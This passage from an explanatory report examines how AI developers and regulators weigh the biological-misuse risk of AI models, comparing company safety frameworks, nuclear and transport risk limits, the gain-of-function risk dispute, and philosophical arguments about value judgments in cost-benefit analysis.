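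Google DeepMind has gone furthest towards estimating harm. The company says in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment to estimate the expected harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" and uses them to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. It also considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial of novices, which appears to be the one that Hong and colleagues later published. Experts considered both the estimates and the trial in reaching a judgment, without a formula to connect them.

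The new method changed at least one result. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off Google DeepMind's early warning for these weapons, and at first the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the full level. Later analysis found that it hadn't. The company then revised its policy to assess expected harm more directly. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the warning, even though it was better than the earlier model at planning some kinds of laboratory work and did about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test. The company still kept the safeguards on.

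Koessler and colleagues had warned that thresholds which ignore likelihood can be too strict, and the revision may have corrected such a mistake. They had also warned that companies have a reason to produce low estimates, and that may instead explain the revision. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Google DeepMind published its conclusion without the estimates.

### When a competitor is less careful

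All three companies allow for the possibility that another developer's model already offers the same help. This corresponds to *s* in the cost-benefit rule, the share of the possible reduction in risk that one developer's refusals achieve. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, and judges that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind can take other public models into account whenever it judges the remaining risk, and notes that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards.

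Before version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. When the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, its board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and sees flexibility as the new policy's basic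 principle.

Each company is right that its safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another company's model. But Koessler and colleagues point out that if every company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor limits this, because two companies that both followed it couldn't keep undercutting each other. But if a competitor without such a rule kept loosening its safeguards, OpenAI could keep loosening its own while staying slightly stricter, as long as it judged that each step added little to the overall risk.

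### Limits in nuclear power and transport

Regulators in some other industries do publish probabilities. They often set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. Here are some of the limits that Koessler and colleagues collected, alongside Righetti's figures for AI-enabled attacks:

| | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| UK nuclear plant, death of a member of the public: "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 |
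| The same: "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances, 1,000 deaths: unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same: acceptable | 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels, 1,000 deaths: acceptable | 1 in 100 billion |
| Righetti's scenario, extra risk of death for the average person | 1.5 in a million |
| Righetti's scenario, extra chance of an epidemic that kills over 10,000 | 1 in 110 |

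The risk to any one person in Righetti's scenario is close to the level British nuclear regulators find broadly acceptable. But the risk of mass death is about 90 times the threshold above which Britain considers transport risks unacceptable, and that threshold is for accidents that kill a tenth as many people. Even with the FRI panel's full package of safeguards, the forecast risk stays about 1 in 1,000 a year above the baseline, which is ten times the same threshold.

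A developer that adopted the British limit for mass deaths and believed these estimates couldn't release such a model. Defenders of AI could fairly reply that the limit covers one kind of transport in one country, while the estimate covers the use of AI worldwide, with far larger benefits. It is also harder to show that an AI model meets a limit. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by testing thousands of valves, and airlines log millions of flight hours that can be compared with the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but no test of a chatbot could show that it raises the chance of an epidemic by less than one in a million.

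Regulators seldom calculated these limits from costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues, and some looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Maritime regulators are an exception. They used company revenue to measure the benefits of aviation, then applied aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths to shipping. Measuring AI's benefits by developers' revenue would miss much of the value of medical research, because little of that value shows up in the revenue.

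Many industries also have a middle zone between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, where operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safeguards until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, which is a stricter test than the cost-benefit rule. In the invented example of dual-use methods, refusing everyone prevented $219 million of harm and lost $400 million of work, so under the cost-benefit rule the developer should answer. Under the nuclear industry's test it might have to refuse, because a cost less than twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

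### What governments ask for

Governments have so far left AI companies to set numerical thresholds. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways.

The EU's AI Act provides for risk measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, including biological ones, but may do so in words such as "moderate". They must also set measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definitions. They must justify the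 risk they accept at each tier, leave a margin for error, and hold a model back if its risk isn't acceptable. This is a stronger duty than the Seoul promise because a regulator can ask to see the reasoning. But each developer proposes what counts as acceptable, so two signatories could choose very different levels of risk.

The British government does attach probabilities to disasters, but for a different purpose. Its National Risk Register rates threats by likelihood and impact, with five bands for each. The likelihood bands, which cover two years for deliberate attacks, are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. On Righetti's figures, and assuming that any such epidemic would reach Britain, the chance of one over two years would rise from 0.3% to 2.1%, which is one band higher. If 2.5 million people died worldwide, Britain's share would be about 20,000 deaths, far above the 1,000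 at which the top impact band starts.

The grid helps officials decide what to prepare for, but no square counts as acceptable or unacceptable. It is too coarse to guide a filter. An AI system that raised the chance from 1.1% to 4.9% would leave the threat in the same square, while one that raised it from 0.9% to 1.1% would move it to another.

### A risk limit behind the capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose choosing a limit on risk and working back to the capability that would cross it. This is a compromise between numerical limits and the companies' current practice. Day-to-day decisions would still depend on the capability, which is easier to test. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to decide what to require of power plants.

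Righetti's model could be used to convert a risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is an extra 0.1% chance of an epidemic per year. In his scenario with AI, each percentage point of laboratory success among STEM graduates adds about 0.08 percentage points to that chance, so the threshold would be a gain of about 1.25 points in a trial. If attackers try a tenth as often as he assumes, the threshold would be 12.5 points. A trial with about a hundred people in each group could detect the larger gain, but detecting the smaller one would take thousands. With a limit of one in a million and his original attempt rate, the threshold would be one extra success among 80,000 graduates, which no trial could measure.

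The main advantage of this method is consistency. Companies now set separate capability thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and other dangers, and may accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing. Expressing every limit in expected deaths would reveal the difference, although Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates could do this without a limit. A limit would also let companies find cheaper safeguards, and let regulators decide how much risk is acceptable without specifying the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that decision.

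Koessler and colleagues don't want the risk limit to be binding yet. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability has large benefits or the estimate seems unreliable. That is sensible given how much the estimates vary, but it also lets a company ignore the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient. To make low estimates harder to engineer, they suggest asking different outside assessors to judge separate steps of an attack, so that no one person controls the total.

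Developers give several reasons for relying on judgment instead of published numbers. Google DeepMind cites the lack of historical data and says that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will need. It also reserves the right to withhold details that attackers could exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that a drawback of this flexibility is that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter Frontier Risk, similarly criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

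Uncertainty is a weak reason to publish no estimate, since a company could give a range, though it is a good reason not to treat a single number as a limit. Security is a better reason to withhold some details. Righetti withheld most of his reasoning about which viruses could cause an epidemic but still published the resulting probability, his range for each input and the total. Google DeepMind, which already estimates expected harm, could do the same.

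## Did numbers settle the earlier dispute over gain-of-function research?

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn how natural strains might become more dangerous. The altered microbe could start an epidemic if it escaped from the laboratory or someone misused it.

The argument over this research is the closest precedent for estimating AI's biological risks. Scientists, officials and a contractor tried to weigh the chance of a pandemic against scientific benefits, and some gave numerical estimates. The dispute began when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, produced bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals whose flu most resembles ours. *Science* and *Nature* published the results in 2012. Flu researchers had by then agreed to a 60-day pause that ended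 up lasting a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

After mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at US government laboratories, the Obama administration imposed a second pause in October 2014, stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid recounts this in a paper that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned to help decide what to do next (Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*).

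### An estimate from accident records

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and wanted a quantitative risk assessment, because arguments in words had resolved nothing. They offered a sample calculation for flu viruses made to spread between mammals:

1. US records showed four accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
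2. Estimates of the chance that an infected worker would set off uncontrolled spread ran from 5% to 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If between 1% and 60% of those infected died, the toll would be between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 60% is the death rate among people known to have caught bird flu.
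4. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the deaths gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

The 2 million figure looks like a mistake. If 24% of 7 billion people caught the virus and 1% of them died, about 17 million people would die, and 0.01% of 17 million is close to the 2,000 in the last step. The paper that Selgelid quotes to summarize the dispute repeats the 2 million figure.

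Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge their numbers and listed reasons the risk might be lower or higher than they estimated. Laboratories doing this work may be safer than average, and an altered virus might be mild in people or fail to spread among them. On the other hand, the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which lowers the apparent accident rate, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

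### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same method and accident records, then adjusted the result for conditions in his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else far less often than once every 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible because the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

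His figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table splits the difference into its parts.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Source of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus, so he counts fewer than one | 4 | Accident records |
| Ten people have access to his laboratory, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Accident records |
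| Sealed cabinets, protective clothing, training, working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Vaccine studies in the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of patients |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | His assumption, with studies cited in support |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 people to one or none | 100 | Hospital policy, assumed to work |
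| Viruses adapted to ferrets spread less well in people | 2 | His judgment from animal experiments |

(The factors are this reference's arithmetic from his figures.)

The three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000 out of the 40 million. Without them, the remaining adjustments would leave between 4 and about 5,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, using Lipsitch and Inglesby's assumptions about how many people a pandemic would infect and kill. Few people would call that negligible, so Fouchier's conclusion depends on those three numbers.

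### Facts, judgments and failures that come together

Even the rows that come from accident records involve a choice. Zero recorded viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below one in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.15% (three divided by the number of laboratory-years), and the top of that range is hardly lower than their 0.2%.

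The choice of denominator matters more. Fouchier divided by 70,000 person-years, counting everyone permitted to handle the dangerous microbes, however rarely they did so. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred records from one US institute that counted hours actually worked in high containment. Those records show three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker per year, roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting rate. Fouchier preferred his newer records because he thought safety had improved, and the institute's figures do go back to 1982.

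Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary, though they agreed that extra precautions deserved some credit. They thought drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice, since staff in the recorded accidents had often been vaccinated and treated too.

Their best objection is that Fouchier multiplied the factors together. This assumes that each safeguard works whether or not the others do, but antiviral drugs and quarantine both fail if nobody notices the exposure. Investigators couldn't identify a direct cause for most past laboratory infections, and in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, material left high containment because staff wrongly believed it was safe. If just one infection in 20,000 went unnoticed and then spread at the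 rate Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, that route alone would double Fouchier's estimate of onward spread (this reference's arithmetic), and nobody could claim to know that the unnoticed share is smaller.

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly and kill fewer people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this undermines the case for the experiments, which were meant to identify natural strains that might threaten people. If the results don't carry over to humans, the warnings won't either. For example, if a quarter of the altered strains would be dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter of the estimate, but health officials who rely on the findings would be preparing for the wrong strains three times out of four. According to Selgelid, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall made the same point in reverse, saying that anyone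 who doubts the benefits because ferrets differ from people should also doubt the risks. Both arguments are right, so an analyst can't combine a low value for the benefits with a high one for the risks when both depend on the same unknown.

### Fourteen deaths a year

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, tried accepting Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year. He supposed that 30 laboratories did this work for ten years, which gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. He then assumed a 10% chance that an infection would become a pandemic, and a pandemic that killed 140 million people:

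0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million = 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year.

Klotz, who works at an arms control organisation, added that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier objected that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safety practices. The number of laboratories changes the total but not the estimate of 14 deaths per laboratory per year. His objection to Klotz's figure for the chance of onward spread mattered far more. Klotz had used 1 in 10, while Fouchier put it below 1 in 100,000. Changing only that input cuts the 14 deaths to less than 0.0014.

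At Righetti's $8.75 million per death, the first figure comes to $122 million a year per laboratory, and the second to about $12,000. This dispute led Farquhar and colleagues to propose charging laboratories for the risk they create. Under that proposal, the higher charge would end the research, while the lower would add little to a grant budget.

Fouchier also misunderstood one of Klotz's calculations. To show what Fouchier's "once in a million years" meant, Klotz calculated that the chance of at least one infection over a million years would be 63%. Fouchier thought Klotz was assuming that his experiments would last a million years, and said he hoped to finish sooner. Klotz later wrote that Fouchier had clearly not understood the method.

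But Fouchier also conceded three points: the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, vaccines weren't available for every strain, and biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. He did not change his position on the chance of spread. The two sides had disagreed about whether the research was safe, and the calculations made it clear that the argument was mostly about how often exposures go unnoticed and how well the precautions work when one is noticed. Both can be studied, at least in part, by checking laboratory workers for unreported past infections.

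### The official analysis

The funding pause was meant to give the government time for a better assessment. In November 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby submitted their article as a public comment to the government's biosecurity advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The government hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to analyse risks and benefits. The board wanted the analysis to cover the risks of laboratory accidents, theft and terrorism, the spread of such work to less careful laboratories, published information that could help an attacker, and harm to farm animals, the economy and public trust. The benefits to be considered were scientific knowledge, better disease surveillance, vaccines and medicines, better-informed policy and economic gains.

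Gryphon's managing director, Rocco Casagrande, told the board in September 2015 that the company would assess benefits such as new vaccines in words, because there was too little data to quantify them. Selgelid saw that this would make risks and benefits hard to compare, since readers may not be able to tell whether an expected number of deaths outweighs a description of better vaccines.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had suggested judging the benefits by asking what the same money and time would achieve in other flu research. By that comparison, unforeseen discoveries are no reason to favour risky experiments, because other experiments produce them too. This is easier than estimating the total value of a line of research, but it still requires a judgment about what the replacement would find. Casadevall and colleagues, who defended the ferret experiments, argued that no other method could have proved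 that bird flu was able to start spreading between mammals.

Deliberate misuse was even harder to estimate. The board included it among the risks for Gryphon to assess, but Selgelid doubted that anyone could estimate the chance of a particular malicious act. Lipsitch and Inglesby had left misuse out of their calculation and asked for a panel of experts to consider it. The figures they disputed with Fouchier and Klotz cover accidents, for which there are records. Righetti's model covers only deliberate attacks, which have left almost no records, so we should expect its inputs to vary at least as much as the accident figures did.

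Selgelid's own paper explains why even perfect figures might not have produced a decision. He invented a case in which regulators either forbid a bird flu project or allow it:

| | Forbid the research | Allow the research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a natural pandemic | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a pandemic started by the research | 0% | 1.1% |
| Worst possible toll | 100 million | 2.5 billion |
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 9.66 million |

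The research saves lives on average because it might lead to better control measures. Using the same table, a regulator who minimises expected deaths would allow it, while one who wants the least bad worst case would forbid it. Selgelid finds each rule reasonable in some situations and too extreme in others. He thinks the choice between them in a democracy should reflect how much risk the public is willing to take.

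The result is also sensitive to small changes. Of the 1.1%, 0.1 percentage points come from accidents or attacks with a virus worse than nature would have produced. Raising that to 0.12 points would make banning the research better on expected deaths too (this reference's arithmetic). Estimates differ by a factor of 40 million, so they can't settle a choice that depends on a change of one fifth.

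Selgelid proposed eight considerations instead of a formula, and a project can do better or worse on each. They include the importance of the question, whether safer research could answer it, whether the people who bear the risk would share the benefits, and whether other countries accept the work. Expected benefits and risks still count, but no threshold determines whether a project passes or fails. This leaves room for judgment, but two honest committees could use the framework and reach opposite decisions.

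### What the government decided

The board advised lifting the pause once the government had a system for reviewing such projects, and the Department of Health and Human Services did so in December 2017. The review policy applied to enhanced versions of pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", according to the definition quoted in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The definition doesn't include a probability or a death toll, so a reviewer couldn't have used either Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate or Fouchier's to decide whether a project was covered.

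People who had to work under the policy had asked for something more concrete than a risk estimate. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) reports that speakers at the board's meeting that January wanted examples of experiments that scientists should and shouldn't perform. The commentary also raised the concern that the pause would drag on while important work went undone, and the pause lasted another 20 months. The new system didn't satisfy the critics either. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews before experiments began and to require approval from senior officials.

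In July 2026 the government replaced its earlier policies, including one from 2024, with a much stricter one. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The ban covers research that has a substantial risk of producing one of several listed outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". Promising to reduce the risk doesn't exempt a project that meets the definition. Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of this research, believes the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026).

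Borderline projects can still get funding, but only after researchers and their institutions analyse the risks and benefits and an independent body confirms that the work isn't in the banned category. A project is borderline if experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so people can disagree about which projects qualify, much as they disagreed about Fouchier's laboratory. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, but a White House office will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

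On bird flu, US policy has ended up close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's position in 2014, although the two sides never agreed on a probability. A ban on listed outcomes let officials act without one. The ban applies even if a project's benefits would be enormous, and nobody has to estimate the lost benefits.

AI developers who refuse a narrow set of topics outright make the same trade. For requests outside that set, the 2015 exchange suggests that publishing an estimate could lead a company to admit, as Fouchier did, which of its factors are assumptions, and could show critics which measurement would change the answer. The company and its critics would be unlikely to agree on a threshold before anyone had taken that measurement.

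## Does the calculation expose the value judgments or move them?

Fouchier and his critics argued at length about the size of a risk, but said much less about how small it would have to be to be acceptable. A cost-benefit analysis of AI refusals seems to separate these questions, because forecasters supply the probability and a government agency supplies the value of a life. Philosophers of science have disagreed for more than seventy years about whether anyone can fully separate them.

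### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do their work without making moral judgments. He thought the usual arguments for this, that scientists choose their topics and have biases, were weak, because the choice of topic comes before the science and a careful scientist tries to keep bias out.

Rudner's argument starts from the fact that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal contaminant should demand more certainty than someone checking belt buckles for defects. He also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain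 reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

When AI companies add safeguards because they can't rule out that a model is dangerous, they accept weaker evidence of danger than a scientist normally would. They do this because missing a dangerous model would be worse than restricting a harmless one.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The scientist can't give one verdict that suits both the vet and the doctor, so she should report the probability and let each decide.

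The method works like a bet. Suppose you think the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If you would enjoy skating as much as you would hate getting wet, skating is worth 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, and you should skate. For someone who gives the ice the same odds but would hate getting wet five times as much as they would enjoy skating, it is worth 4 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −1, and they should stay on the shore.

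Under Jeffrey's division of labour, forecasters would estimate how much an AI refusal lowers the chance of an epidemic and how many people the epidemic would kill. The value of a statistical life (VSL) would reflect how much money people will give up for safety, and a developer would only have to multiply the three figures.

Rudner had already answered a version of this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3% must accept the hypothesis that it is 0.3%, and so must again decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his own view.

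The objection matters because it applies to the forecasts. The median in FRI's later survey was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and someone chose to summarise the forecasts by their median.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but thinks his conclusion holds for people who advise policymakers. They have to choose a form in which to report their results, and making that choice for a public decision involves value judgments. The staff who write an AI company's risk report are in much the same position. Executives deciding whether to release a model will probably ask whether the risk is too high, and "somewhere between 0.005% and 1%" doesn't answer that question.

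### Choices that come before the probability

Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* took the argument further in 2000. Inductive risk, a term she borrowed from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel applied it to the acceptance of theories. Douglas pointed out that scientists can also make harmful mistakes earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. The people who use those results never see most of these choices, so they can't apply their own values to them.

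Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, in rats, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Another pathologist re-examined the slides for the EPA in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each evaluation produced different counts. The seven couldn't agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer protects the public but may cause needless regulation, while counting none of them avoids needless regulation but may leave the public at risk.

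Regulators also had to decide whether there was a safe dose. The study used 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect an effect in one rat out of a hundred, so finding no extra cancers at the lowest dose didn't show that the dose was safe. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed there wasn't, such as the United States. That gap is much larger than the gap between high and low estimates of the value of a life.

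Active Site's laboratory trial of novices involved similar choices. Under the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers accept about a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had a 64% chance of missing an effect that doubled the odds of success. That balance suits a scientist who mainly wants to avoid a false discovery, but someone more worried about an epidemic might prefer more false alarms and fewer misses. The choice of whom to count also mattered, since AI's benefit in cell culture was significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

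Jeffrey's side has a good answer to part of this. Hong and colleagues published the whole confidence interval for the main result, which readers can use whether or not anyone calls the result significant. But the interval doesn't let readers undo earlier decisions, such as recruiting novices and simplifying the cloning task. They can't calculate from it how trained biologists would have done.

Douglas doesn't claim that values can replace evidence. Wanting a model to be harmless is no reason to believe it is. Where a mistake is very unlikely, its consequences hardly matter to the choice of method. Her argument applies to AI and biology because mistakes there are likely and could have serious consequences.

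### Which judgments a reader can undo

The table lists the main judgments in the published estimates. The last column shows whether someone who disagrees with a judgment could replace it with their own.

| Judgment | How the studies made it | Can a reader undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers count | Righetti counts lone actors and groups of up to five. FRI's later survey counts any human cause, including accidents. | No, someone would have to estimate the missing groups |
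| Minimum death toll | More than 10,000 for Righetti, at least 100,000 for FRI's later survey, 1% of humanity for Clancy's source | Roughly, by assuming how tolls are distributed |
| Who sits on the panel | Clancy's figure for the added yearly risk of death is 18 times higher with biosecurity experts than with superforecasters | Only among the people asked, and only if the study publishes their answers |
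| Median or mean | About 12,000 or 50,000 extra deaths a year from the same model | Yes, if the study publishes the distribution |
| Price of a death | $1.3 million to $8.75 million on Righetti's list | Yes, by multiplying |
| Future people | Righetti leaves extinction out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 1.6 million years of future lives. | Yes, if the chance of extinction stands separately |
| Which requests are legitimate | Wintermute and colleagues class as routine some work that SecureBio would reserve for verified scientists | Only if the developer publishes examples |
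| How to act on wide uncertainty | Neither FRI nor Righetti proposes a rule | There is no rule to undo |

Most of the moral criticism targets the monetary value placed on a death, but that is among the easiest judgments to find and change. The choice of panel may matter more, and readers can't work out what a different panel would have said. A cost-benefit calculation therefore makes some value judgments easy to see and leaves others hidden in numbers that look like facts.

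The minimum death toll used to define an epidemic has a large effect on the estimated probability of one but little effect on a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that attacks with ten times the death toll are a third as likely, as in the work that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, up to a maximum of 10 million deaths. Raising the minimum toll from 10,000 to 100,000 would then remove two-thirds of the attacks from the count, but only about 7% of the expected deaths (this reference's arithmetic). A developer that published only the probability could therefore make the risk look three times smaller by raising the minimum.

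### Eighty-five-fold and sevenfold

The highest price of a death on Righetti's list is about seven times the lowest. His 90% credible interval for the yearly probability of an epidemic in his main AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, an 85-fold range. This difference can make the dispute seem to be mostly about facts, as if ethics could wait until the facts are better known.

But a developer has to choose now, while the range is still this wide. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a tenth of the deaths in Righetti's AI scenario. The table shows how much lost research would be worth accepting in return, depending on which part of his distribution the developer acts on.

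| The developer acts on | Deaths prevented per year | Break-even at $8.75 million | Break-even at $1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median | 1,400 | $12 billion | $1.8 billion |
| The mean of a fitted log-normal | 5,800 | $51 billion | $7.5 billion |
| The 95th percentile | 30,500 | $267 billion | $40 billion |

(This reference's arithmetic.)

All the rows in this table are based on the same evidence, yet the choice of row changes the answer 22-fold, three times as much as the choice of price. The choice of row depends on how cautious the developer thinks it should be with other people's lives. This choice matters more when the facts are more uncertain.

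An economist could object that only the middle row makes sense. Under the rule Jeffrey used for the skater, a rational person multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results, which gives the mean. The mean already accounts for uncertainty about the probability. Only someone who departs from the rule would be making a separate choice about caution.

This objection would be strong if there were one distribution that everyone should believe, but here there isn't. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap, and the fitted mean depends heavily on the worst outcomes. Jeffrey noted that many statisticians thought no numerical probability could be justified in some cases, and that some of them instead used minimax, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

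Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic as a general rule, because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear and acts on it. A terrorist really is an opponent, so this criticism is weaker for deliberate attacks than for most scientific questions. It still partly applies, because an attacker can choose when and where to strike but not how well a virus spreads. Jeffrey admitted that some situations call for as much caution as possible, but said nobody had worked out which ones.

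Better evidence could narrow the range, and waiting for it may be wise. But until a better trial has results, a loose filter puts the risk on everyone who might catch the virus, and a strict one puts it on patients whose treatments arrive later.

### The case for calculating

Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, gives a qualified defence of cost-benefit analysis. He argues that without some idea of costs and benefits, regulators are making "a stab in the dark". In his view, people judge risks badly and swing between hysteria and neglect, and counting helps to show which dangers are serious. He cites studies that found some American regulations cost $100,000 or less per life saved, while others cost tens of millions. If those figures are right, moving money from the more expensive rules to the cheaper ones would save many more people.

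His other argument is against the main alternative, the Precautionary Principle, which has more influence in Europe and calls for regulation even when the science is uncertain. Sunstein thinks it approaches incoherence, because regulation creates risks of its own and the principle would forbid those too. With an AI filter, for example, the worst result of answering a virology question is an epidemic, and the worst result of refusing is an epidemic for which the vaccine arrives late. A developer can't decide from precaution alone which risk should count for more.

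Cost-benefit analysis doesn't always favour industry, despite its reputation for excusing inaction. Sunstein describes how the judge Richard Posner used it to argue for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, including climate change. Posner thought people neglect such risks because they seem so unlikely.

Righetti makes a narrower claim for his model, saying that numbers help show how uncertain the overall risk is and where experts disagree, while a qualitative account adds detail from people who know national security. He also published a simple version online where readers can enter their own values and see the result change.

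His own estimate supports his argument. Because he published his inputs, a reader can discover that his "expected" deaths are medians and that he seems to have raised the price of a death along the way. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can check its estimates for similar problems because it hasn't published them.

### The case against

Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, criticised cost-benefit analysis for environmental protection. They returned to the subject in a book, *Priceless*, which Sunstein's essay reviews. According to Sunstein, they object to putting a price on deaths because they think the price hides moral and political judgments that nobody has defended openly. They don't object to listing a policy's probable effects.

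Critics object partly to how the value of a life is estimated from wages. Workers often don't know the risks of their jobs and have few alternatives, so a small wage premium doesn't show that they place a low value on their lives. Some studies find that non-union workers get little or no extra pay for danger, and that Black workers get much less than white workers. An analyst who averages such figures builds the unfairness of the labour market into the value of a life.

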